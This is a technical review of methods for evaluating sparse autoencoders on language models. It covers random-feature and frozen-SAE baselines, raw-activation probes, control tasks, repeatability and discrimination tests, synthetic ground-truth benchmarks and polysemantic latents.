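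Korznikov and colleagues report scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing and 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict from a short description whether a latent is active on a text. They conclude that good scores on these measures don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

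In that summary, however, the frozen score of 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, while the frozen reconstruction and editing scores come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. No single frozen SAE matches the trained one on every measure. The Frozen Decoder comes closest on single-latent probing but is much worse at causal editing.

On single-latent probing, the gap of 0.029 is about as large as the trained SAE's variation between seeds, which has a standard deviation of 0.026, or 2.6 points. If PolySAE's scores vary as much between seeds, its average gain of 0.7 points on Gemma-2-2B outside language identification could easily be noise.

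### Why random directions carry class information

Unlike useless latents, which look good only by luck on the training texts, most random directions carry a little real information about the class.

Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activation on positive texts and the average on negative texts. Along a random direction $u$ of length 1, the two classes differ on average by

$$u \cdot \delta = \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

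where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $\delta$. This is zero only if the two are exactly perpendicular. In $n$ dimensions, $\cos\theta$ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or 0.021. The largest of 73,728 draws lies about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a cosine of 0.09.

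The best random direction matches $\delta$ poorly, but it can still get a noticeable score. Suppose the texts in each class are equally spread out in every direction, and the class averages lie 6 standard deviations apart. A probe along $\delta$ would be right 99.9% of the time. Along the best random direction, the averages would be 0.54 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would be right 61% of the time.

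Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can raise the score of random features. If all the variation lay in 100 dimensions, the best cosine would be about 0.4 and the accuracy about 88%. Because the random score depends on how the activations vary, researchers have to measure it for each model and layer.

Testing on held-out texts doesn't remove this effect, because the class averages really differ along $u$ and so differ on new texts too. Shuffling the labels doesn't expose it either, because a random latent with a real class difference will score higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones.

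The calculation suggests that dictionary size matters less than Korznikov and colleagues imply. They attribute the high probing scores to size, since some of a dictionary's tens of thousands of latents are bound to correlate with a concept. But the best of only 100 random directions would have a cosine of 0.05, more than half that of the best of 73,728. A smaller SAE, such as one with PolySAE's 16,384 latents, therefore needs a random baseline just as much.

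### How random the frozen SAEs are

A probe's inputs are latents, which the encoder computes. The Frozen Decoder version has a fully trained encoder, so its score of 0.69 isn't the score of random features. Korznikov and colleagues also drew its decoder directions to match the covariance of real activations, so they pointed more often in directions where activations vary a lot. With directions drawn uniformly at random, the score was 0.669.

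The Soft-Frozen Decoder's directions can still change considerably. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, far more than the 0.09 that the best random direction achieves. The authors calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of containing a given feature's exact direction, but this doesn't rule out a substantial partial match. They also tried stricter limits, and probing accuracy was 0.637 with a cosine limit of 0.95, compared with 0.659 at 0.8.

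The Frozen Encoder is the closest of the three to a random floor for probing. The next table compares its scores, for weights drawn uniformly at random, with those of the trained SAE and the best frozen SAE in each setting. All scores are for one latent. In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent is zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

| Model and layer | Design | Fully trained | Best frozen SAE | Frozen Encoder |
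|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | BatchTopK | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.638 ± 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | JumpReLU | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.702 ± 0.009 | 0.635 ± 0.010 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | BatchTopK | 0.806 ± 0.032 | 0.758 ± 0.037 | 0.722 ± 0.026 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | JumpReLU | 0.813 ± 0.028 | 0.736 ± 0.042 | 0.701 ± 0.016 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | BatchTopK | 0.766 ± 0.039 | 0.752 ± 0.046 | 0.713 ± 0.010 |
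| Llama-3-8B, 16 | JumpReLU | 0.798 ± 0.034 | 0.768 ± 0.040 | 0.682 ± 0.014 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on these tasks. The Frozen Encoder's gain over guessing is between 61% and 80% of the trained SAE's gain. Most of a typical single-latent score can therefore be reached without training the encoder's weights.

The trained SAE still has the highest mean in every row. Its average lead over the best frozen SAE is 3.3 points with one latent and 4.7 with five. Choosing the best frozen SAE after seeing the scores slightly inflates the frozen score. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests on single-latent probing, and the trained SAE was significantly better in 21. With three seeds per SAE, the other nine tests are weak evidence that the two are equal. They describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

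One failed run, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500 with every seed. A probe without information gives the same answer for every text, and its accuracy should average exactly 0.500 only if the classes are balanced, so SAEBench's tasks are almost certainly balanced. If Koromilas and colleagues kept that balance and their scores really are F1, most of their standard SAEs did worse than always answering "positive".

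### Probes on the raw activations

Random features give a lower baseline for the score, and the model's own activations give an approximate upper bound. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack, and encoding usually loses some.

Kantamneni and colleagues used this comparison to test whether SAEs help with a practical task. They expected SAEs to have an advantage when training data are poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to fit noise. Their main tests used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and the 113 datasets described earlier.

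As baselines, they trained five kinds of probe on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset they picked the probe with the best validation score and recorded its AUROC on the test texts. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and picked again. The change in test AUROC shows what SAEs add for someone who already has the other methods.

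With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation texts for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUROC. This can happen because a probe sometimes scores best on validation texts by luck.

The four harder conditions gave SAEs no clear advantage either. The authors tested scarce data with as few as two training texts, and class imbalance by varying the share of positives. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although SAE probes scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets. To test label noise, the authors flipped up to half of the training labels. They compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, since noisy validation labels can't reliably identify the best probe. The SAE probe again did no better on average.

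The fourth condition was covariate shift, in which the test texts differ in kind from the training texts. Across eight datasets, the changes included a different language, altered spellings of names, and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression on the activations generally performed better under these shifts than the SAE probe. The results for the other conditions also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

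If a latent detects sentiment well but a probe on the raw activations does better, sentiment was already detectable without the SAE. The SAE may still have isolated the concept in one unit without using labels, which the raw probe can't do. The raw probe also has thousands of weights fitted to the labels, while a single-latent probe has one weight and an offset, so a closer comparison for $k = 1$ is the best single neuron, chosen in the same way as the latent. If the latent doesn't score higher than that neuron, the SAE hasn't improved on the units the model already had.

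### Letting people choose the latents

Some researchers think automatic probing is the wrong test. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued this in reply to Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, who had reached a similar negative result. The DeepMind team trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A probe on the whole activation was nearly perfect even on the new data. Probes on several latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but did less well on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected.

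According to Marks, this kind of experiment mainly tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not beat an ordinary probe. He considers it fairer to let people decide which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents.

Marks takes his example from his earlier work on predicting professions from biographies, where gender was correlated with profession in the training data. The researchers removed the latents related to gender from the classifier. They didn't need labelled examples that separated gender from profession, which few other methods can do without. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the texts also works well, so the task was easier than he had thought. He still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

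A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. Either the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to learn it, and in both cases the SAE didn't supply what the task needed. The team still found the latents useful for checking data. One latent separated harmful from harmless requests well, apparently by responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting this flaw in the data helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison may understate what the SAE contributed.

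Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to testing Marks's proposal on their own tasks. They took the eight latents with the largest mean differences, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and kept only the top-ranked latents. On texts unlike the training data, this raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but failed on a third. For the phrase "living room", the second model ranked a latent for living rooms first and a latent for laboratory equipment last, but the laboratory equipment latent did slightly better on French texts (0.648 compared with 0.640). These results are weak evidence against Marks's proposal because language models chose the latents from imperfect descriptions.

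Human selection also changes what F1 measures. If a person picks a latent by reading the texts that activate it, before seeing any probing scores, F1 tests whether that person understood the latent correctly, and it needs no correction for a search through thousands of latents. If the software picks the latent by mean difference, F1 tests whether any latent in the dictionary tracks the label.

### Arbitrary labels

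*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) keeps the features and replaces the labels, the reverse of a random-feature baseline. At the time, researchers were training probes to predict grammatical properties of words, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's representations. A flexible probe could succeed by memorising the right answer for each word, which would reveal little about the model.

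In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can only learn the labels by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 0.97 on the real task and 0.92 on the control task, and another scores 0.95 and 0.70. The first has a selectivity of 0.05 and the second 0.25, so the second probe's result is better evidence about the model, even though its accuracy on the real task is lower.

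A probe on one latent can hardly memorise anything, so the original worry about memorisation mostly disappears. But searching for the best latent can still fit random labels, as a flexible probe can. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of reviews of kettles, novels, toasters and lamps, and coin flips put kettles and novels in group 1 and toasters and lamps in group 2. A latent that is active on every kettle review and no others finds half of group 1 with no false positives, so its accuracy is 0.75, and it will do equally well on new reviews. If the best latent for sentiment has an accuracy of 0.80, its selectivity is only 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05.

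With 100 equally common products, 50 in each group, the kettle latent would find 2% of its group and have an accuracy of 0.51. Control scores therefore depend on how many distinct items share the labels, and a paper's selectivity can't be interpreted unless the paper reports that number. Shuffling the labels text by text is the extreme case, where nothing learned from them carries over to new texts.

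A control task is most useful at $k = 1$ when a dataset covers only a few topics or sources, because almost any way of grouping them may then have a matching latent. It can't replace the random-feature comparison, because a random direction could also have fairly high selectivity. For example, if the direction picks up a real difference between positive and negative reviews, it could score well on sentiment and near chance on arbitrary groups of 100 products.

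### Which comparisons to report

A report of F1 or W1 should include at least the first, second and fourth of these comparisons, and the third when the dataset covers few topics.

| Comparison | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Always answering "positive" for F1, shuffled labels for W1 | A score that needs no information about the class |
| An SAE with a frozen random encoder | A score that needs no trained encoder weights |
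| Arbitrary labels shared by topic or source | A dictionary with a latent for almost any grouping |
| The best single neuron and a probe on the whole activation | A latent that adds nothing to the model's own units, or misses much of what they encode |

The random SAE needs the same dictionary size, sparsity, pooling and selection rule as the trained one, and both need to be run with several seeds. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running all three of their frozen versions and comparing them with the trained SAE separately on each measure. For probing alone, the Frozen Encoder is the most informative of the three. PolySAE has an ordinary encoder, so one set of random encoder weights could serve as the baseline for both PolySAE and the standard SAE.

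Korznikov and colleagues didn't compute W1, so they provide no random floor for it, but the argument about class averages still applies. A random latent will usually have a W1 above zero however many texts the dataset contains, and some latents in a random dictionary will have a fairly large W1. Anyone who measures this floor should first standardise the latents or replace their values with ranks. Otherwise the comparison will partly reflect the size of the random weights, which the researcher chose.

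## Tests of whether probing scores track feature quality

Baselines show how much of a score comes from training, but not whether the SAE with the higher score has better features. Chanin tested this for six of SAEBench's measures, including both variants of sparse probing. A trustworthy measure should give the same SAE nearly the same score every time, separate SAEs that differ, and rank better SAEs higher when the true features are known. A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. An SAE's file size, for example, is perfectly repeatable but unrelated to feature quality.

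### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin tested repeatability by running each measure five times, with different random seeds, on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65,000 latents (layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B). Because the SAE was the same in every run, any variation in the scores came from the evaluation.

| Probing variant | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
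| SAEBench's original, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SAEBench's original, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The last column is the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores that would be significant at the 5% level if each SAE were scored once. If the two SAEs are equally good and a single score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. If σ were known, 95% of differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ.

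But σ has to be estimated, and an estimate $s$ from five runs is imprecise. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times $s$. Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

With $s$ = 0.009, this gives 0.035. A new SAE therefore has to beat an old one by 3.5 percentage points on SAEBench's original single-latent probing, compared with only 0.4 points on sae-probes.

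Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs per SAE, it becomes $t \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ has $2S - 2$ degrees of freedom. This is about 2.3$s$ for three runs and 1.5$s$ for five. For the original variant at k = 1, these thresholds are about 0.020 and 0.013. Chanin's paper gives lower multipliers, 1.6 and 1.0, but they don't follow from its formula.

The noise also differs between SAEs. For the original variant at k = 1, the standard deviation was 0.004 on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, 0.006 on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and 0.003 on one for Llama-3.1-8B. On the Llama SAE, sae-probes was just as noisy. The 0.035 threshold is therefore a rough guide, and a careful comparison needs repeated runs on the SAEs being compared.

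These thresholds are all for accuracy, and F1 needs separate ones. F1 could be noisier because a shift in the probe's cut-off can change F1 while leaving accuracy the same. On balanced data, a probe with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 has an accuracy of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.70. If a slightly different training sample lowers the cut-off and raises both rates by 0.1, accuracy stays at 0.70 but F1 rises to 0.73. Since sae-probes already reports F1, estimating its noise only requires repeating the runs.

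If the thresholds for F1 turned out to be similar, PolySAE's lead of 0.7 points at k = 1 in the TopK results on Gemma-2-2B would be indistinguishable from noise. The standard SAE's lead of 7 points at k = 5 would still be well above the threshold.

A reliable difference in score between two SAEs applies only to those two SAEs. Supporting a claim about a design requires training several SAEs, because Korznikov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.026 between training runs, which is about three times the evaluation noise in the table.

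### Telling SAEs apart

Chanin then trained SAEs to see which measures could tell them apart. The first set had two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with one of each type using 50 active latents per token and the other using 100. Each was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, with 28 checkpoints saved.

Scores on both probing variants rose during training, as a measure of quality should. Two other SAEBench measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, fell at many of their settings. Both measure how deleting latents affects a probe. Chanin recommends against using either.

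To measure how well each score separated the four SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints of a single SAE. The ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes. For SAEBench's original probing, it was 4.2 at k = 1 and 2.8 at k = 10. Both probing methods can therefore separate SAEs this different. Reconstruction error had the highest ratio, 14.2, but it is a poor guide to feature quality, so a high ratio alone doesn't validate a measure.

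The second set was harder to tell apart and closer to everyday research. It had four variants of the Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes training sampled at each step, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds on 300 million tokens, then split the variation in each score into the parts due to the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint.

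| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint | Rank correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| sae-probes, k = 16 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| SAEBench's original, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| SAEBench's original, k = 5 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

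In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores had a share above 0.20: four reconstruction scores, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and one of the RAVEL scores. SAEBench's original probing at k = 1 had a share of 0.05, which the noise simulations exceeded about a fifth of the time.

Under that score, each of the three training seeds had a different best variant. If a researcher had trained only one SAE per variant, the apparent best variant would have depended mostly on the seed. Three different best variants would also occur 38% of the time if the best variant for each seed were random, so the variance shares are stronger evidence.

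Measures that give consistent scores can still rank different SAEs best. With all three seeds, sampling two dictionary sizes per step gave better sae-probes scores at k = 5, while sampling one gave better reconstruction error. Across the more informative measures, the mean rank correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). For SAEBench's original probing, the correlation between rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 was −0.4. With four SAEs, 9 of the 24 possible orders would give a value that low or lower, so this isn't evidence of a real conflict, but it does mean that a ranking at one value of k can't replace a ranking at another.

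The choice of probing variant can also change how successful a new design looks. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a design called MF-SAE beat the available baselines on SAEBench's original probing tasks at both layers and both sparsity levels tested. On the 113 sae-probes datasets, the improvement was only marginal.

### Activations built from known features

A repeatable score that separates SAEs could still be measuring the wrong thing. Checking for that requires the true features, which are available only in synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a dataset from 16,384 known features, each a fixed random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. Every activation is a weighted sum of the features that are present:

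$$x = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if the feature is absent) and $b$ is a constant offset. On average, 34 features are present at a time.

The features follow some patterns expected in real models. A few features are common and most are rare. About two thirds belong to trees, where a feature can be present only if its parent is, and no two features with the same parent occur together. This imitates concepts such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal". Many feature directions also overlap, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

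An SAE trains on the activations without access to the true features. It has only 4,096 latents, since SAEs for real language models are also thought to have fewer latents than the model has features. Researchers can compare the SAE with the true features in two ways.

Direction match pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine between each decoder direction $w_j$ and its partner:

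$$\text{direction match} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j} \lvert w_j \cdot d_{i(j)} \rvert$$

It equals 1 if every latent has exactly the direction of its own feature. Random directions would score roughly 0.15.

Firing F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times. For each latent, it takes the best-matching true feature and treats any latent activation above zero as a prediction that the feature is present. It then averages the F1 scores over latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this "probing F1", but unlike the probing F1 discussed so far, it uses no probe or fitted cut-off.

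The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, reached a firing F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974. Some of that gap may come from the cut-off, which was tuned for every regression probe but fixed at zero for the latents.

The benchmark doesn't establish which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran it with their own training settings and found that TopK SAEs recovered the features best, with average similarities of 0.644 and 0.825 at two sparsity levels, while Matryoshka SAEs did worst, at 0.309 and 0.375. They used a slightly different similarity score, but a gap this large suggests that training settings strongly affect the results.

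### How probing compares with the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and tested them on 92 probing tasks. Some tasks test whether a single feature is present. Others test for a combination of two or three features, which imitates a concept like "the letter L" that a model might represent as "capital L or small l". Chanin assumed that the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tasks about the other features are negative controls, because success on a feature an SAE hasn't learned shouldn't depend on how good the SAE is.

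The table gives the rank correlation between probing accuracy and each truth score.

| Features in the task | Direction match, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | Firing F1, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, tracked | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Several, tracked | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Several, some tracked | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
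| One, untracked (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| Several, untracked (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

Probing accuracy correlates fairly well with direction match when the SAE tracks at least some of the features. This is the best available evidence that a higher probing score means better features. At k = 1, the setting that comes closest to testing individual latents, the correlations are between 0.48 and 0.70, so an SAE can still score higher than one whose directions are better.

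The controls show no positive correlation with firing F1 and at most a weak one with direction match. Several correlations are clearly negative, perhaps because cleaner latents carry fewer traces of other features. But the controls failed on two altered versions of the data, in which features were present more often or varied more in strength. There, the correlation between direction match and accuracy on single untracked features rose to about 0.7 at k = 16. Chanin attributes this to probes detecting an untracked feature through latents for features that tend to occur with it.

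The drop from 0.76 to 0.49 for single tracked features is probably due to saturation. At k = 16, nearly every trained SAE has an accuracy above 0.99 on these tasks, so probing can't separate them even though their direction match ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. Combinations are harder to detect, so their scores can vary more, which would explain why their correlations are highest at k = 16. Language identification, a real benchmark task, could also be saturated, since even PolySAE's baseline reached an F1 of 97.8 on Pythia-1.4B.

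### Why probing forgives a latent that fires too often

Probing scores track direction match better than they track firing F1, even though direction match depends only on the decoder and a probe uses only the encoder's output. The probe's cut-off causes this difference.

Suppose a feature is present in 5% of activations. Its latent has the value 5 whenever the feature is present, but also the value 0.5 on 30% of the other activations. Firing F1 counts every nonzero value as a detection, so most detections are false alarms:

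$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05} = 0.26$$

A probe can get an F1 of 1 by placing its cut-off at 2, above the weak activity. The weak activity lowers W1 only slightly, from 5 to 4.85.

Someone who wants to use the latent as a detector can apply the probe's cut-off. But anyone who takes an active latent to mean that the concept is present, for example when listing the concepts in a text, would be wrong most of the time. In Chanin's SAEs, firing F1 fell as the number of active latents rose in four of the five designs, while direction match held steady or improved. An SAE can therefore keep a good probing score while its latents become less selective.

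### Damaged and perfect SAEs

Chanin also deliberately damaged a 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. At k = 5, this version's accuracy was 0.857 on SAEBench's original probing, compared with 0.858 for the intact SAE, and both scored 0.881 on sae-probes. Shuffling lowered the RAVEL score for causal editing from 0.697 to 0.290.

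Probing can't detect this damage because it doesn't use the decoder, and W1 can't detect it either. Direction match would also miss it, because it compares the set of directions with the true features without checking which latent each direction belongs to. All three can give a high score to an SAE whose latents don't do what their activity suggests.

Another version had random weights, with thresholds tuned so that about as many latents were active as before. Its probing accuracy fell to 0.744 and 0.745 on the two variants. The drop reflected the damage, but Chanin warns that a casual reader could think such a score came from a weak but meaningful SAE.

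On the synthetic data, Chanin also included a perfect SAE as a control, with latents that have exactly the right directions and values. Spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, which shows a fault in that metric.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran similar checks on SAEs for image models. Only their own two measures reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. They matched latents to concepts labelled by people, then tested the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute. Pairs of texts that differ in one attribute could provide a similar check for language models, because the researcher knows what changed even without knowing the model's true features.

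### Limits of the audit

Real features may not be linear directions, as the synthetic features are by construction. Each synthetic example is also a single activation, so the test doesn't cover pooling over a text's tokens. When Chanin trained five new SAEs on each of three altered versions of the data, the correlations between direction match and accuracy on single tracked features at k = 16 were 0.90, 0.00 and 1.00. Five SAEs are too few for a precise estimate, but the spread is a reason not to rely on the exact values in the table.

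The tests of discrimination used one layer of one language model. The four very different SAEs were each trained with only one seed, and the Matryoshka variants may still have been improving after 300 million tokens. Chanin co-authored both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so the criticism of SAEBench comes from one of its own authors. No independent group has yet tested whether SynthSAEBench is a good source of ground truth.

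### Running the same tests on W1

The six audited measures did not include W1, so there is no comparable evidence that a larger W1 means better features. The same tests would work for W1, with one addition at the start.

Another test could compare an SAE with a rescaled copy in which every latent's value is multiplied by 3 and its decoder direction is divided by 3. A measure of feature quality should give both SAEs the same score. Raw W1 would triple, but W1 divided by the latent's standard deviation, or computed on ranks, would stay the same.

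A second copy should multiply each latent by a different factor. This could change which latent has the largest mean difference, and therefore change F1 even at k = 1. In the earlier example of two latents with mean differences of 3 and 0.9, multiplying the second by 4 would cause it to be selected, raising F1 from 0.46 to 0.95. Standardising the latents before selecting them would prevent this.

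To test repeatability, researchers would compute W1 on one SAE with at least five evaluation seeds and apply the 3.93$s$ rule. They should use a version of W1 that passed the rescaling test and record which latent each run selects, since switching between two latents of different sizes could cause most of the noise.

Chanin has published the SAEs and checkpoints from both sets, so the discrimination test wouldn't require training new ones. The average size of the latents should be reported alongside W1, because if latents grow during training, raw W1 will rise even when the classes become no easier to separate. Raw W1 might also separate designs very consistently only because each design learns latents of a characteristic size.

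On SynthSAEBench, researchers would compute W1 between activations with and without a given feature, then compare how W1 ranks the 35 SAEs with how direction match and firing F1 rank them. Untracked features would again serve as controls. The perfect SAE's latents equal the true feature strengths, which average about 5 when the features it covers are present and are zero when they are absent, so its raw W1 would be about 5. Any SAE with slightly worse latents that were twice as large would have a higher W1.

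Every step should include random SAEs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* does this for a different property, the similarity of SAEs trained with different seeds. It reports every score next to the value for a random dictionary. In some short training runs, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random value.

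The same tests should be run on AUROC for comparison. A standardised W1 would be worth reporting if it tracked direction match better than AUROC did. Otherwise, AUROC would be the better choice.

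## What separating two classes leaves out: other meanings and missed cases

A probing dataset tests a latent against one concept in a limited range of texts. A latent can score well on the dataset and still be misleading, because it also responds to things the dataset doesn't contain or because it misses cases the dataset rarely includes.

### Meanings that the test set lacks

Suppose a latent fires on every French text and no German text in a test set of novels and news articles. Its F1 is 1, and its W1 is as large as the strength of its activations allows. The latent also fires on legal prose in any language, but neither score reflects this because the test set contains no legal prose. In a general collection of 100,000 texts, with 300 in French and another 5,000 of legal prose, only 6% of the texts that activate the latent would be French, so anyone who read a random sample of them would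 call it a legal latent.

Precision can also fall sharply when a latent has no second meaning, if the concept is rare. Suppose a different latent fires on 95% of French texts and 5% of all others. On a balanced test set, its precision is 0.95. In the collection of 100,000 texts, it fires on 285 of the 300 French texts and 4,985 of the other 99,700, so its precision is 285 / 5,270, or about 0.05.

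The choice of negative examples determines which other meanings a test can rule out. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a probe can't distinguish this neuron from one that responds to all political content, including party names. If the negatives are random words, the probe can't distinguish it from a neuron for people in general. Their own language tasks used Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, so a high score doesn't show whether a "French" neuron also responds to French novels.

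In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across four text collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in one dataset is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron or direction represents, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every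 interpretation on several datasets.

Training a sparse dictionary reduces this mixing of meanings but doesn't eliminate it. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a latent from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. The latent fires inside the documentation of Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but in many unrelated contexts at lower strengths. A probe's cut-off could exclude these weak activations, in which case F1 wouldn't reveal them.

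### Starting from the latent instead of the concept

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) started with each latent and searched for a concept that matched it, the reverse of the order used in benchmarks. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Each sentence has properties that a latent might respond to, such as whether the recipient is Mary, whether the repeated name is John, and which of the two names comes first. For each latent, they computed F1 between the set of sentences on which it was active and every property on their list, and took the property with the highest F1 as the latent's interpretation.

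Scoring a latent against a list of properties can expose a mistake that ordinary probing would miss. If a latent has an F1 of 0.8 for positive sentiment and 0.95 for book reviews, it is probably a book latent. But the method can only find meanings that are on the list, and only in the kind of text being tested. The properties also need to be simple because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, the property "one of the sentences that activate this latent" always has a perfect F1 without explaining what the latent means.

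The highest F1 also has to exceed the F1 from labeling every sentence positive. If each name order occurs in half of the sentences, that baseline is 0.67 for "the recipient comes first".

Makelov and colleagues found interpretable latents for the task, but also cases of "over-splitting", in which an SAE spreads a binary property over many latents that have no clear interpretation. In such cases, a search for the best single latent could give a low F1 even though the SAE has kept the information.

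Words with several meanings allow a more direct test of whether a latent mixes meanings. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as when astronauts walk in "space" and a man has a "space" between his teeth. For each sentence they found the latent with the highest value on the shared word, then counted how many pairs had each of the four combinations of same or different meaning and same or different latent.

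| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top latent | True positive | False positive |
| Different top latents | False negative | True negative |

Plain ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that designs with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity don't necessarily separate meanings better. But their TopK SAEs kept 96 to 384 latents active per token, versus 64 in the PolySAE comparison, so the ranking may not apply to sparser SAEs.

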